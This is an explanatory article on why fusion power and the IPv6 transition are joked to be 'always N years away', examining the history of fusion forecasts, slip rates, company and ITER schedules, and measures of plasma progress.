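# Technologies that are "always N years away": fusion power, IPv6 and the record of long-range forecasts

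## What does it mean to say a technology is always N years away?

"Fusion is 30 years away, and always will be" is an old joke about fusion power, the generation of electricity by merging light atomic nuclei. People make this kind of joke about a technology when the predicted wait for it is about as long today as it was decades ago. According to the technology site Hackaday, network engineers joke that the switch from IPv4 to IPv6, the older and newer of the internet's two addressing systems, is "always a few years away".

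### Where the saying comes from

Nobody has identified who first made the fusion joke. The earliest printing in Barry Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, a page of dated quotations, is from BusinessWeek in 1990. In it, the physicist Robert L. Park repeated the joke as something people had long been saying and added that the figure now seemed to be 60 years. U.S. News and World Report printed a variant in 1991 in which fusion is the energy source of the future and always will be. The complaint was in print by September 1980, when the Christian Science Monitor's *US scientists see 'takeoff' for fusion power in 10 years* described fusion as a field whose payoff "seems always to lie 20 years in the future".

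The number of years in the joke varies. Park said 30, the 1996 Wilson Quarterly item *On Fire for Fusion* has 20, and a reader questioning fusion researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2012 said 50. The joke is therefore poor evidence of what any forecaster said, and one has to check the forecasts themselves.

Popik treats the fusion joke as modeled on an older saying, that Brazil is the country of the future and always will be. Dadush (2014), in *Brazil's Economic Future*, thinks the phrase "country of the future" was probably coined by Stefan Zweig, an Austrian writer who fled to Brazil from Nazi persecution. Zweig's essay with that title dates from 1941, and HuffPost reports that Brazilians replied that Zweig was right, and unfortunately Brazil will always remain the land of the future.

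Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with 60 years in the field, offered a harsher version in a letter to Physics Today. He recalled briefings in which the fusion reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and 30 years away when they were 30 (Turchi, 2022, *Fusion power's future*). In his version, the wait grows with the age of the programme, a pattern that has a statistical interpretation as well as a comic one.

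### Fusion power and IPv6

A fusion plant would heat two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, to hundreds of millions of degrees, until their nuclei collide hard enough to merge. The merged nuclei weigh slightly less than the originals, and the lost mass is released as energy, which would boil water to drive a turbine. The Sun's gravity holds its fuel together, but engineers on Earth have to confine the hot fuel with magnets or crush small pellets of it with lasers. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, announced a scientific gain above 1, meaning that the fuel released more fusion energy than the lasers delivered to it. That figure leaves out the energy lost in running the equipment. Researchers interviewed for Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* in 2026 listed what a power station still lacks: wall materials that survive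 years of radiation, a way to breed tritium inside the plant, and, for the laser approach, a machine that fires about ten shots a second instead of the present one to three a day.

IPv6 is a set of rules for addressing data sent over the internet. Each packet of data carries the numerical address of its destination. IPv4 writes that address in 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and engineers could see by 1990 that the supply would run short. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published the first specification of IPv6 in December 1995. IPv6 addresses have 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. An IPv4-only device cannot communicate directly with an IPv6-only one, so networks have to run both systems side by side, which engineers call dual stack, until they can retire IPv4. In the meantime, they have stretched the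 IPv4 supply with network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. *The IPv6 transition* (2024), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, estimates an average of about seven devices per IPv4 address.

Fusion power still has to be invented, in the sense that nobody can buy a working plant. IPv6 already exists, and Linux, Windows, macOS and the main phone systems all include it. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (Michaelson, 2026) reports that about half of Google's users reached the company's services over IPv6 in April 2026. It still has to be adopted by a very large number of network owners, who each decide for themselves. Predicting a date for fusion therefore means guessing how long some hard problems in physics and engineering will take to solve and who will pay for the work, while predicting one for IPv6 means guessing when other people will act.

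Fusion and IPv6 also differ in what counts as arrival. A demonstration plant, the first fusion plant meant to feed the grid, will either deliver electricity or not. IPv6 adoption is gradual, and its level depends on what is measured. In *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿*, 宫 (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua that 77% of China's internet users were active on IPv6 in December 2025, but IPv6 carried only 34% of network traffic. A network engineer writing to NANOG, a mailing list for North American network operators, asked whether adoption had an end point and whether success required someone to turn IPv4 off. John Curran, who heads the North American address registry, says it does not. In the Internet Society's *IPv6 just turned 30 and still hasn't taken over the world*, he calls IPv6 a success because it absorbed the growth that would otherwise have fallen on IPv4. A forecast that the world will "switch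 to IPv6" by some year cannot be right or wrong until the forecaster specifies a measure and the share that would count as switching.

### Three claims in one joke

Someone who says that fusion is always 30 years away may mean that the dates past forecasters gave have gone by without it, or that the remaining wait is no shorter than it was. Often they also mean that the technology will never come, so people can ignore anyone who forecasts it. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

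To show that a forecast missed its date, one needs the original forecast, the year it was made and a clear statement of the event it predicted, and the predicted year must have passed. The last condition is easy to forget. Gizmodo's reporter, looking for the origin of the joke, found a researcher's recollection from the 1960s that put fusion 50 years off. That date fell in 2010 or later, so in 1990 it was at least 20 years too early to say the forecast had missed.

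Successive forecasts have to be compared to tell whether the wait has shrunk, because the predicted wait can fall even when every forecast date is missed. Suppose an institute said in 1980 that a machine was 20 years away, in 2000 that it was 10 years away, and in 2010 that it was 5 years away. It missed every date, but its estimate of the wait fell by three quarters. Something similar may be true of fusion. Shutaro Takeda's survey of 45 publications found that the typical wait had fallen from about 28 years to about 18. A constant wait does not mean that research has stood still, either, since people can learn a great deal about a problem and discover that more of it remains than they had thought. In Slashdot's *MIT Fusion Researchers Answer Your Questions*, the researchers took the joke to imply that the field had made no real progress, and replied that this was "simply not true".

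Fusion's supporters think the phrase does harm when people conclude from it that the technology will never come. Rezwan, in the forum thread *"Fusion is always 20 years away" joke*, complained that the joke "has the effect of dismissing fusion". Supporting that conclusion would require knowing why the dates slipped and whether the cause will persist. A physical obstacle that nobody knows how to get round would support it, but a shortage of money would not. Carlos Paz-Soldan names money as the main cause in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, but has an interest in that answer as director of a fusion research centre.

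The inference has also failed before. Engineers used to say that gallium arsenide, a rival to silicon for making chips, was the technology of the future and always would be. Fred Schindler, who worked on it at the defence company Raytheon from the early 1980s, says that this reputation lasted well into the 1990s, and that most people now carry a few pieces of gallium arsenide in their phones. Turchi remembers the same joke, again with a figure of 30 years, about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft. Two examples that people remember because they succeeded can't show how often such technologies arrive, but they do show that a technology can arrive after a long run of disappointment.

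If forecasters have repeatedly been wrong about when a technology will arrive, that is a reason to distrust their next date, but it may not be a reason to doubt that the technology will eventually work.

### Forecasts, targets, plans and promises

Much of the confusion about missed dates comes from treating every date as a forecast, a statement of what its author expects to happen. The 2024 APNIC article contains a clear forecast. In it, Geoff Huston, the registry's chief scientist, fitted a straight line to measurements of IPv6 use since January 2020 and found that the line reaches 100% in late 2045. The only assumption, Huston wrote, is that "tomorrow is going to be a lot like today". The article presents the date as a sign that something had gone badly wrong, not as something Huston hoped for or proposed.

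A target is a date or level that an organisation resolves to reach, and the organisation may make it much more ambitious than it expects to achieve in order to encourage effort. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, reports that the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in 1980, set the turn of the century as the target for a working plant. No such plant existed in 2000, so the United States failed to do what its law called for, but this doesn't show what the legislators, or the physicists who advised them, thought likely. Exceeding a target can mislead too. According to the Xinhua report, China exceeded all eight of its main IPv6 targets for the five years to 2025, but that alone doesn't show whether adoption went unexpectedly well or the targets were low.

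The designers of IPv6 planned a transition in two phases, in which everyone would first add IPv6 alongside IPv4 and then phase IPv4 out. They meant networks and devices to have IPv6 before the IPv4 addresses ran out. But Huston recalls that nobody gave the transition much thought, because IPv4 had spread so fast that they expected IPv6 to take off by itself. The plan therefore relied on a forecast that hardly anyone had examined.

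A date can also be a promise to funders. In the 1980 Christian Science Monitor article, John Clarke, a senior fusion official at the US Department of Energy, said "we are confident we will have a package we can deliver in 10 years". The month before, the House of Representatives had voted 365 to 7 to speed up the fusion programme and had authorised a large increase in its funding, and the Senate was about to vote on a similar bill. Clarke may well have believed the date, but an official who names one while a legislature is deciding on the budget has reasons to do so that a disinterested forecaster lacks. His package was a clearly defined concept for a prototype power plant, which might turn into hardware by the end of the century. The newspaper reported in its headline that scientists saw "takeoff" for fusion power in 10 years, so a reader who remembered only the headline would have dated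 fusion a decade too early by Clarke's own account.

Many dates are also conditional forecasts, which depend on a stated condition such as a level of funding. Paz-Soldan explains that the "decadal timescale" now used by fusion researchers depends on sustained investment and is not a promise of fusion in exactly ten years. Other forecasts give a best case. According to OODA Loop's *Fusion, forever the energy of tomorrow?*, the physicist Richard Post published a chart in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1971 that showed commercial fusion by 1990. Post labelled it an optimist's timetable. If the condition is not met, the forecast has not been tested. This protects a forecaster only if the condition was stated at the start, since one can be added to almost any missed date afterwards.

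### Horizon, forecast date and slip rate

Three quantities measure how a predicted date recedes. The horizon, N, is the number of years from when someone makes a forecast to the date they predict. The forecast date is the predicted calendar year, which equals the year of the forecast plus N. The slip rate is the number of years the forecast date moves later per calendar year.

Take an invented case. In 2000 an expert forecasts that a technology will arrive in 2030, and in 2020 the same expert says 2040. The horizon was 30 years and is now 20. The forecast date has moved 10 years later while 20 years went by, so the slip rate is 10 divided by 20, or 0.5. The horizon gives the same answer. It changed by −10 years over 20 years, a slope of −0.5, and 1 plus −0.5 is 0.5. This holds in general:

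slip rate = 1 + slope of N over time

The 1 is there because N is counted from the current year, so if N stays the same, the forecast date moves forward one year every year. The table shows what other answers in 2020 would have meant for the expert who said 2030 in 2000.

| Forecast date given in 2020 | Horizon in 2020 | Slip rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10 years | 0 | The date has held |
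| 2040 | 20 years | 0.5 | The date has slipped, but the wait is shorter |
| 2050 | 30 years | 1 | Always 30 years away |
| 2070 | 50 years | 2 | The wait has grown by a year each year |

The bottom row is Turchi's variant, in which N equals the age of the programme. The slip rate can also be negative, which means the forecast date is moving earlier.

Any constant slip rate below 1 leads to an arrival date, and a rate above 0 makes that date later than forecast. At a rate of 0.5, the forecast wait shrinks by half a year each calendar year, so a technology said in 2020 to be 20 years away would arrive in 2060. This is an extrapolation that assumes forecasters will keep revising at the same pace.

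A slip rate is meaningful only if the forecasts behind it concern the same event. Comparing a 1980 forecast for a prototype with a 2020 forecast for commercial power doesn't show how far either has slipped. When one person revises a date, the difference reflects a change of mind, but dates from two people may differ because one of them was always more optimistic. With many forecasts from different people, one can plot N against the year of each forecast, fit a line and add 1 to its slope to estimate the slip rate, but the result still depends on who was publishing forecasts in each period.

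## What dates were given for fusion power, and what became of them?

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva. He told the delegates that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades, or by 1975. Nobody had a fusion power station by then, but Bhabha had predicted only a method for releasing the energy under control, and people can reasonably disagree about when that came. A European experiment called JET briefly produced 16 megawatts of fusion power in 1997, though heating the fuel took more than that, and the National Ignition Facility passed scientific breakeven in 2022. Bhabha's date was 22 years too early if JET's result counts, and 47 years too early if breakeven is required.

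### From ZETA to the turn of the century

In January 1958 Britain seemed far ahead of Bhabha's schedule. Physicists at Harwell, the country's atomic research laboratory, announced that a ring-shaped machine called ZETA had produced neutrons, which are a sign of fusion in deuterium. John Cockcroft, the laboratory's director, told reporters he was 90% certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot gas. In May the laboratory withdrew the claim. Instabilities had accelerated a small number of nuclei into collisions, and the gas as a whole was much cooler than the physicists had thought. The mistake could easily have led to wrong forecasts, since anyone who believed in those four months that the hardest step was over had good reason to expect power stations soon.

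Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints a forecast that David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT, gave Science News in February 1968. Rose thought that full-scale development could begin within five years, and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 years after that to reach the grid. The two stages add up to 25 to 35 years, which gives a date between 1993 and 2003. The item's heading, "Power within 30 years", turned Rose's range into a limit and dropped the "might".

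Most of the dates Americans gave over the next dozen years were similar. Post's optimistic timetable had commercial fusion by 1990, a 1976 government plan gave different dates for different levels of funding, and the 1980 Act set a target of the turn of the century. By 2003, the end of Rose's range, nobody had started to build a demonstration plant.

In an update written 50 years after the original item, Temming put the first fusion plants on the grid no sooner than 2040 and called that estimate optimistic. Compared with Rose's range, the forecast date had moved back by at least 37 to 47 years in 50, or about 0.75 to 0.95 years for each year that passed. This rate comes from only two forecasts by different people, and a better estimate needs many more.

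### A survey of 45 publications

Takeda, Keeley and Managi collected such forecasts for their 2023 survey. They searched three academic databases for terms such as "fusion power" combined with phrases such as "years away", and followed references from one publication to the next. They kept 45 publications from 1985 to 2022, including technical reports, government documents and magazine articles as well as journal papers.

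They recorded how many years each text gave before fusion would arrive (the horizon, N), using the midpoint if it gave a range. They sorted the figures into two groups, one for a demonstration plant and one for the first commercial plant. Where a text didn't specify which it meant, they decided from the context.

They then fitted two kinds of curve to each group. The first was a straight line, which assumes that N changes by the same amount every year. Both lines sloped downward, one by 0.4319 years per year and the other by 0.2521. The slip rate is the slope plus 1, which gives rates of about 0.57 and 0.75. The forecast date therefore receded by roughly six to seven and a half years for every ten that passed.

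The paper is inconsistent about which slope belongs to which event. It first assigns the steeper one to the demonstration plant. The next sentence reverses this, with the wait for that plant shortening by 2.5 years a decade and the wait for a commercial plant by 4.3. The paper's second kind of curve gives some support to the second version. On it, the wait for a demonstration plant ends up only 1.5 years shorter than it was 30 years earlier, which a steep downward line would fit badly. But this is an inference, so it is safer to treat 0.57 and 0.75 as a range that covers both events.

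The second kind of curve was a cubic, which can rise and then fall, and it fitted the data better than the straight line. In this fit, the expected wait for a demonstration plant peaked at 29.2 years in 2006. The wait for commercial fusion peaked at 53.0 years in 2001, when forecasters expected it in the 2050s. The paper gives the demonstration-plant curve's values for now and for 10, 20 and 30 years ago. If "now" is 2023, these values convert to the following forecast dates and slip rates.

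| Year of forecast | Expected wait (N) | Forecast date | Slip rate over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 years | about 2012 | |
| 2003 | 28.3 years | about 2031 | 1.9 |
| 2013 | 27.8 years | about 2041 | 0.95 |
| 2023 | 17.8 years | about 2041 | 0 |

Between 1993 and 2003, the forecast date for fusion power slipped by nearly two years for every year that passed, as in Turchi's version of the joke. Over the next ten years it slipped by almost exactly one year per year, as in the ordinary version. Forecasters in 2023 named the same year as forecasters in 2013, so the wait had shortened by ten years.

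Takeda and colleagues concluded that the saying is "proven wrong, technically speaking", but whether it holds depends a great deal on the starting year. Their conclusion is fair for the last decade of the series. Over the whole 30 years, though, the predicted date slipped by 28.5 years, a slip rate of 0.95. Between the first and last rows, fusion went from 19 years away to 18, which is very close to what the saying claims, though with a smaller number of years.

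Even the encouraging figure in the last row needs some caution, because a cubic is least reliable near the ends of the data. The four figures are enough to reconstruct the curve. Extended forward, the curve reaches a wait of zero in about 2032, nine years before the date it gives for forecasts made in 2023. Extended back to 1985, it gives a wait of only five to seven years, when the official American target was still 15 years away. The middle of the curve, where the wait lengthens and then shortens, is more reliable than its ends.

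### What the survey counted as a forecast

The authors say that their search was not systematic and that they may have missed some publications that mention a date.

A more serious problem is that Takeda and colleagues counted people who were quoting someone else. If an author wrote that fusion is proverbially 30 years away, the survey could record a forecast of 30 years. They argue that authors choose whom to cite, so the figure an author cites probably reflects the author's own feeling. That may be true of a physicist who cites a colleague's estimate with approval, but it is not true of a writer who repeats the joke to dispute it or to introduce an article. The search terms included "always years", which made the survey likely to find people repeating the joke. One of the 45 publications is a 2022 article called *Nuclear fusion: always 10 years away*. Such entries give the same round number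 whatever year they appear in, so they tend to flatten the trend and push the measured slip rate towards 1. The real forecasts may have moved more than the survey found, in both directions.

The 45 entries are also not all independent. They include two editions of one book, from 2005 and 2012, three papers with the same lead author and a chapter that Takeda co-wrote. Only seven date from before 2000, so the 1993 figure in the table is based on only a few publications. Another 13 date from 2020 to 2022. Several of the recent entries are news articles about start-up companies, whose founders give earlier dates than government laboratories do. Some of the shortening since 2013 must therefore come from a change in who was being quoted, and the survey cannot separate that from earlier forecasters changing their minds.

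### The same record, read the other way

The physicists Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, draw the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They plot forecasts made between 1986 and 2025, which other people had compiled, with the year of each forecast on the horizontal axis and the year it named on the vertical axis. They fit one straight line to the forecasts for demonstration plants and another to those for commercial power, and draw a diagonal where the two years are equal. They take fusion to arrive where a fitted line meets the diagonal, since at that point people are forecasting it for the current year.

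The slope of the fitted line on a graph like this is the slip rate. A line with a slope of 1 runs parallel to the diagonal, while a shallower one eventually meets it, perhaps a long way off. Rafelski and Steinmetz judge from their lines that a conventional reactor using magnetic confinement "would not become available in the foreseeable future", but in discussing the graph they give neither a slope nor a year when the lines would cross.

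The disagreement with Takeda and colleagues is smaller than it looks. The survey reports a wait of 17.8 years for 2023. If the wait keeps shrinking by 0.43 years per year, the rate of one of the survey's straight-line trends, it will reach zero after 41 years, in 2064. At 0.25 years per year, the rate of another, it will take 71 years, until 2094. So the wait can be getting shorter, as Takeda and colleagues emphasise, without the trend leading to a working plant within the careers of people now in the field. If the last ten years, in which the forecast date held still, are a better guide than the whole record, a working plant would arrive in about 2041.

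Rafelski and Steinmetz favour small laser-driven systems and fuels that release few neutrons, and they describe ITER, the large international experiment under construction in France, as the main obstacle to newer approaches. A few paragraphs after the graph, they write that they would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to ITER were running before 2039, which is itself a forecast with a horizon of at most 13 years. They therefore apply the collective record to a design they reject but not to the designs they like, even though they say the graph includes all fusion projects. They also have physical reasons for doubting large magnetic machines, chiefly the difficulty of handling fast neutrons, but those reasons do not depend on the graph.

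### Company dates that have already passed

Private companies have generally predicted fusion power sooner than laboratories have, so some of their dates have already passed. In October 2014 Lockheed Martin, the American aircraft and weapons maker, announced a design for a fusion reactor small enough to fit on a truck. The project leader, Thomas McGuire, expected to test the design within a year, have a prototype in five years and have reactors ready for use in ten. The last two dates, 2019 and 2024, passed without a reactor.

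In January 2019 Michl Binderbauer, chief executive of the Californian company TAE Technologies (formerly Tri Alpha Energy), said that the company would commercialise its technology in about five years. TAE had no power plant in 2026, when the Nuclear Industry Association (2026), the British trade body, reported that TAE was preparing to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange.

Helion, a Washington state company backed by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had the most precise date of the three. In 2021 it said that Polaris, its seventh prototype, could demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. Net electricity means a machine generates more electricity than it consumes, a much harder test than scientific breakeven. Polaris did not do this in 2024. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the company has since changed the goal for Polaris to "demonstrating electricity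 from fusion", which requires only that some of the fusion energy ends up as electricity. Helion says "net electricity" had no clear definition in the industry and confused people, but Neuhauser points out that other developers use the term routinely.

Most of the more than 50 companies in the industry have never named a year that has already arrived, so three well-known misses are not a fair sample. They do show how a missed goal can go unnoticed. If Polaris turns some fusion energy into electricity in 2027, Helion will be able to announce that it has met its goal, and readers would have to check the 2021 wording to see that the original goal was still unmet.

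### Helion's 2028

Something similar may be happening to the most prominent date still open. In 2023 Helion contracted to supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts from Orion, a plant to be built in Washington state, and the wording of the date has changed several times since.

World Nuclear News' *Helion begins work on fusion power plant* reported that Helion originally expected Orion to be online by 2028 and to reach at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up. In July 2025, Helion (2025) wrote that it was still on track to supply Microsoft with energy from the plant by 2028. In February 2026 its chief executive, David Kirtley, told Fortune (2026) that the company was on schedule for "first electrons to the grid in 2028", a milestone he called aggressive. Helion had not yet begun to assemble the reactor. Later that year it removed from its website the prediction that Orion would begin producing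 electricity by 2028. Helion's *The world's first fusion power plant* now gives "initial operations beginning in 2028", without defining initial operations.

That summer Jackie Siebens, the company's public affairs director, told a conference in Boston that "in no universe" would Orion reach full operation at 50 megawatts in 2028. Full power would come in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. The original plan already allowed a year of ramp-up after 2028, so full power has slipped by a year at most if Orion manages the early end of that range. More importantly, it is unclear what must happen by the end of 2028. Siebens said the contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and to begin operations by then, but Neuhauser could not establish whether this includes supplying any electricity. The forecast year has not changed since 2023, so the slip rate appears to be zero, but it is no longer clear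 that the forecast is for the same event.

Some physicists doubt that Helion will have any electricity to supply. In a 2026 paper, Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses, and he told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude". Nicolas describes himself as a pessimist about every fusion company. Karl Lackner, also in 2026, questioned Helion's assumption that it can keep the nuclei in the fuel much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion replies that its design recovers electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and that it can complete the fusion and the recovery before the nuclei cool. The company publishes less about its research than its competitors do, so outsiders have little data with which to check these claims. A demonstration of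 net electricity from Polaris would settle much of the argument.

### The 2030s

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that came out of MIT, has kept its main date for longer. At its launch in March 2018, its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said it could put fusion power on the grid in 15 years, or by 2033. In 2024 the company announced a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia for the early 2030s, so the slip rate over those six years was close to zero.

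The step before it has moved, however. Near Boston, the company is building SPARC, an experimental machine meant to pass scientific breakeven without sending power to the grid. In 2018 the plan was to finish it by 2025. The company later moved the date for breakeven to 2027. Mumgaard told reporters that SPARC was about 80% complete in August 2026, according to Utility Dive's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reported the new funding that month. The original schedule left about eight years after SPARC to learn from it and build the power plant, and the present one leaves six or fewer. A company can absorb delays this way for some time without changing its final date, but once the slack is gone, further delays move that date too.

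The industry as a whole also expects the 2030s. In the 2026 edition of an annual survey by the Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, 71% of the 56 companies that responded expected the first fusion plant to deliver commercial electricity "by the 2030s", the Nuclear Industry Association reports. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) compares this with the first survey, in 2021, when just over two-thirds named the 2030s and a further 20% a later decade, and takes it as a sign that confidence has grown. A rise from a little over 67% to 71% in a small and changing group of companies is weak evidence of that. The expected decade did, however, stay the same over those five years.

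World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* reports that in the previous year's survey (2025), 84% of companies expected fusion electricity on the grid before the end of the 2030s and 53% expected it by 2035. The fall from 84% to 71% in a year could mean that some companies have become less sure. It could also come from the wording, because "by the 2030s" might suggest an earlier deadline than "before the end of the 2030s", or from the membership, since six companies joined the survey and three left. Andrew Holland, chief executive of the Fusion Industry Association, wrote in its report on the 2025 survey, the *2025 Global Fusion Industry Report*, that fusion is no longer a dream "perennially deferred" to 20 years from now.

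These are the views of companies that need investors, and people who run public laboratories tend to name later years. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) quotes Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, who is confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. He expects such a plant to need about ten years of testing, and puts a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. Cowley's date for a working pilot plant is close to the companies' dates, but they differ over how long it would then take to develop a plant that a utility would buy. A survey question about the first plant "to deliver commercial electricity" does not distinguish between these two kinds of plant.

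### ITER

ITER has the longest series of official dates for a single machine. When its members signed the founding agreement in 2006, they planned to start it up in 2016. In 2016 they adopted a new schedule with a start in 2025, which was still the plan when Temming wrote. In 2024 the project moved the start of research operations to 2034. The planned start was ten years away in 2006, nine in 2016 and ten in 2024. Between 2006 and 2024 the date moved back 18 years, a slip rate of 1.

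Comparing ITER's planned 2025 start with the one now planned for 2034 is a little unfair to the project, because the event changed along with the date. The 2025 start was to be a brief, low-power test with much of the inner equipment still missing, while the 2034 start would use a more complete machine and go straight into a research programme. The date for the first experiments with deuterium and tritium is a steadier measure. It moved from 2035 in the 2016 schedule to 2039 in the 2024 schedule, which is four years in eight, a slip rate of 0.5.

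Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experimental machines to produce substantial fusion power within the next decade, though perhaps in bursts of no more than 20 seconds. He says nobody could sell power produced that way. ITER has no turbine, so even if it burns deuterium and tritium in 2039, the first electricity from that line of research will have to come from another machine.

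## Did fusion come late because progress stopped or because money was short?

Critics often take fusion's missed dates as a sign that the research got nowhere, while many fusion scientists blame a lack of government funding. Good records exist on both points. Physicists have measured how close their machines come to a self-sustaining reaction since the 1950s, and in 1976 US officials estimated how soon they would have a working plant at each of several funding levels.

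### The Lawson criterion and the triple product

At fusion temperatures, deuterium and tritium form a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from the nuclei. The plasma cools by giving off X-rays and leaking heat. Each fusion reaction produces a neutron, which escapes with 80% of the energy, and a helium nucleus, which heats the surrounding fuel with the other 20%. If the heat from the helium makes up for all the losses, the plasma needs no outside heating, and physicists say it has ignited. John Lawson of Harwell worked out the conditions for a useful energy gain in a secret 1955 report, which was published in 1957. Physicists call these conditions the Lawson criterion.

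The result depends on three quantities. The density, n, is the number of nuclei per cubic metre. Physicists give the temperature, T, in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. The energy confinement time, τ, is how long the plasma would take to lose all its heat at its current rate.

Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, derive the condition by setting gains equal to losses. Each cubic metre of plasma holds heat equal to 3nT, so it leaks 3nT/τ every second. It radiates Cn²√T, where C is a constant. Fusion releases n²⟨σv⟩E/4, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature and E is the energy of one reaction. A fifth of this stays in the plasma as helium heat, and outside heating supplies the fusion power divided by Q, the gain. The balance is therefore:

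(0.2 + 1/Q) × n²⟨σv⟩E/4 = Cn²√T + 3nT/τ

Dividing by n², solving for nτ and multiplying by T gives the triple product that a plasma needs to reach a gain of Q:

nTτ = 3T² ÷ [(0.2 + 1/Q) × ⟨σv⟩E/4 − C√T]

For deuterium and tritium, the required triple product is lowest at about 14 keV, or 160 million degrees. At that temperature, breakeven (Q = 1) requires 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³, and ignition, where 1/Q falls to zero, requires 2.9 × 10²¹. Ignition is about six times harder because the plasma must stay hot without outside heating, which at breakeven supplies five times as much heat as the helium does. Below 4.3 keV, or 50 million degrees, the fuel cannot ignite however well the machine confines it, because it radiates more energy than the helium can replace.

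These thresholds are for an ideal plasma with the same temperature throughout and no impurities. Real plasmas are hottest in the middle and pick up atoms from the walls, so they generally need a higher triple product. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026), a study of fusion costs, uses 6 × 10²¹ for ignition, about twice the ideal figure. Two plasmas with the same triple product may also have quite different gains, because a machine can make up for low density with longer confinement but can't make up for the wrong temperature.

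### The magnetic machines, 1957 to 2023

Wurzel and Hsu (2025) updated their compilation of published results in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. The table gives some of the values for magnetic machines and the factor by which each fell short of ideal ignition. All but ZETA are tokamaks, a type of ring-shaped magnetic chamber that Soviet physicists developed.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Short of ignition by a factor of |
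|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA, Britain | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3,200,000 |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 145,000 |
| 1976 | PLT, United States | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 900 |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 24 |
| 1991 | JET, Europe | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 4.8 |
| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.7 |
| 1997 | JET, Europe | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 6 |
| 2021 | JET, Europe | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 13 |
| 2023 | JET, Europe | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 21 |

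ZETA, the machine behind Harwell's withdrawn claim, fell short of ignition by a factor of more than three million. From T-3 to TFTR, the large tokamak at Princeton, the record for fusion's main measure rose about 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling roughly every 20 months, so research did not stall in that period.

The record triple product then stopped rising. Extending the trend in 1995 would have put ignition conditions around 1998, but no tokamak in the compilation has beaten TFTR's figure since. The triple product is also an imperfect guide to gain. TFTR's record shot had nuclei at 43 keV, three times the optimal temperature, and much cooler electrons, and its gain was only 0.16. JET's best shot, in 1997, had a lower triple product but a gain of 0.63, with 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating. That is still the highest gain of any tokamak.

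JET ran with deuterium and tritium again in 2021 and 2023 and set new records for fusion energy released in one shot. One shot released 59 megajoules and another 69, about five times as much as the 1997 shot with the best gain. The gains were only 0.33 and 0.37, but JET's physicists wanted long, steady burns and practice for ITER in these campaigns and weren't trying to beat the 1997 gain. The falling numbers at the bottom of the table therefore don't show that physicists had become worse at running tokamaks.

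The plateau came because a bigger plasma holds its heat for longer, and by the 1990s physicists had got most of what they could from machines of JET's size. TFTR closed in 1997 and the United States built nothing larger, while Europe and Japan relied on ITER, which is still unfinished. Wurzel and Hsu list a projected triple product of up to 7.4 × 10²¹ for ITER. SPARC, the Commonwealth Fusion Systems machine, is meant to get nearly as high in a much smaller chamber by using stronger magnets. Both projections are upper limits, and the designers' minimum goals are a gain of 10 for ITER and 2 for SPARC.

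### The National Ignition Facility

Laser fusion overtook tokamaks while progress in tokamaks stalled. In September 2013 a shot at the National Ignition Facility released 14 kilojoules, less than 1% of the laser energy that went in. The gain reached 0.69 in August 2021. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules (Osolin, 2024, *LLNL's Breakthrough Ignition Experiment Highlighted in Physical Review Letters*). This was the first gain above 1 in any fusion experiment.

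The fuel released only about 1% as much energy as the experiment drew from the grid. A speaker at the press briefing put the grid energy at about 300 megajoules (Rev, 2022), and *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) gives more than 300 to 400. The designers chose the laser for the best chance of ignition, without much regard to efficiency, so a newer laser would do better, but breaking even would require a very large improvement.

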